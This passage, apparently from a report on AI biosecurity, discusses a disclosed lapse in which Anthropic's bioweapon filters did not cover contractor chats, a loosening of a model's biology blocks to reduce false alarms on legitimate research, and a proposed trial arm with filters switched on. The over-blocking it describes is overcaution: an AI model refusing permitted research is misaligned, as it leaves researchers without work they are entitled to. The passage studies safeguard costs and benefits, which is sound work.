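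Real filters are imperfect, partly because companies don't apply them everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered these contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, adds that the company then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The lapse shows that companies can reduce part of the misuse risk by switching on a safeguard they already have, which may be far cheaper than research. It doesn't show how much risk that removes, since contractors are not a sample of would-be attackers.

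Filters also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Any estimate of a filter's value should account for the honest research it obstructs, which also limits how strict a company will be willing to make the filter.

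A trial like Hong's could measure the benefit more directly by adding a third group that uses the same models with the filters switched on. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much of the models' help the filters remove. With completion rates near 5%, though, the trial would need many more participants or easier tasks. It would also still measure success in a laboratory, which is several steps short of a catastrophe.
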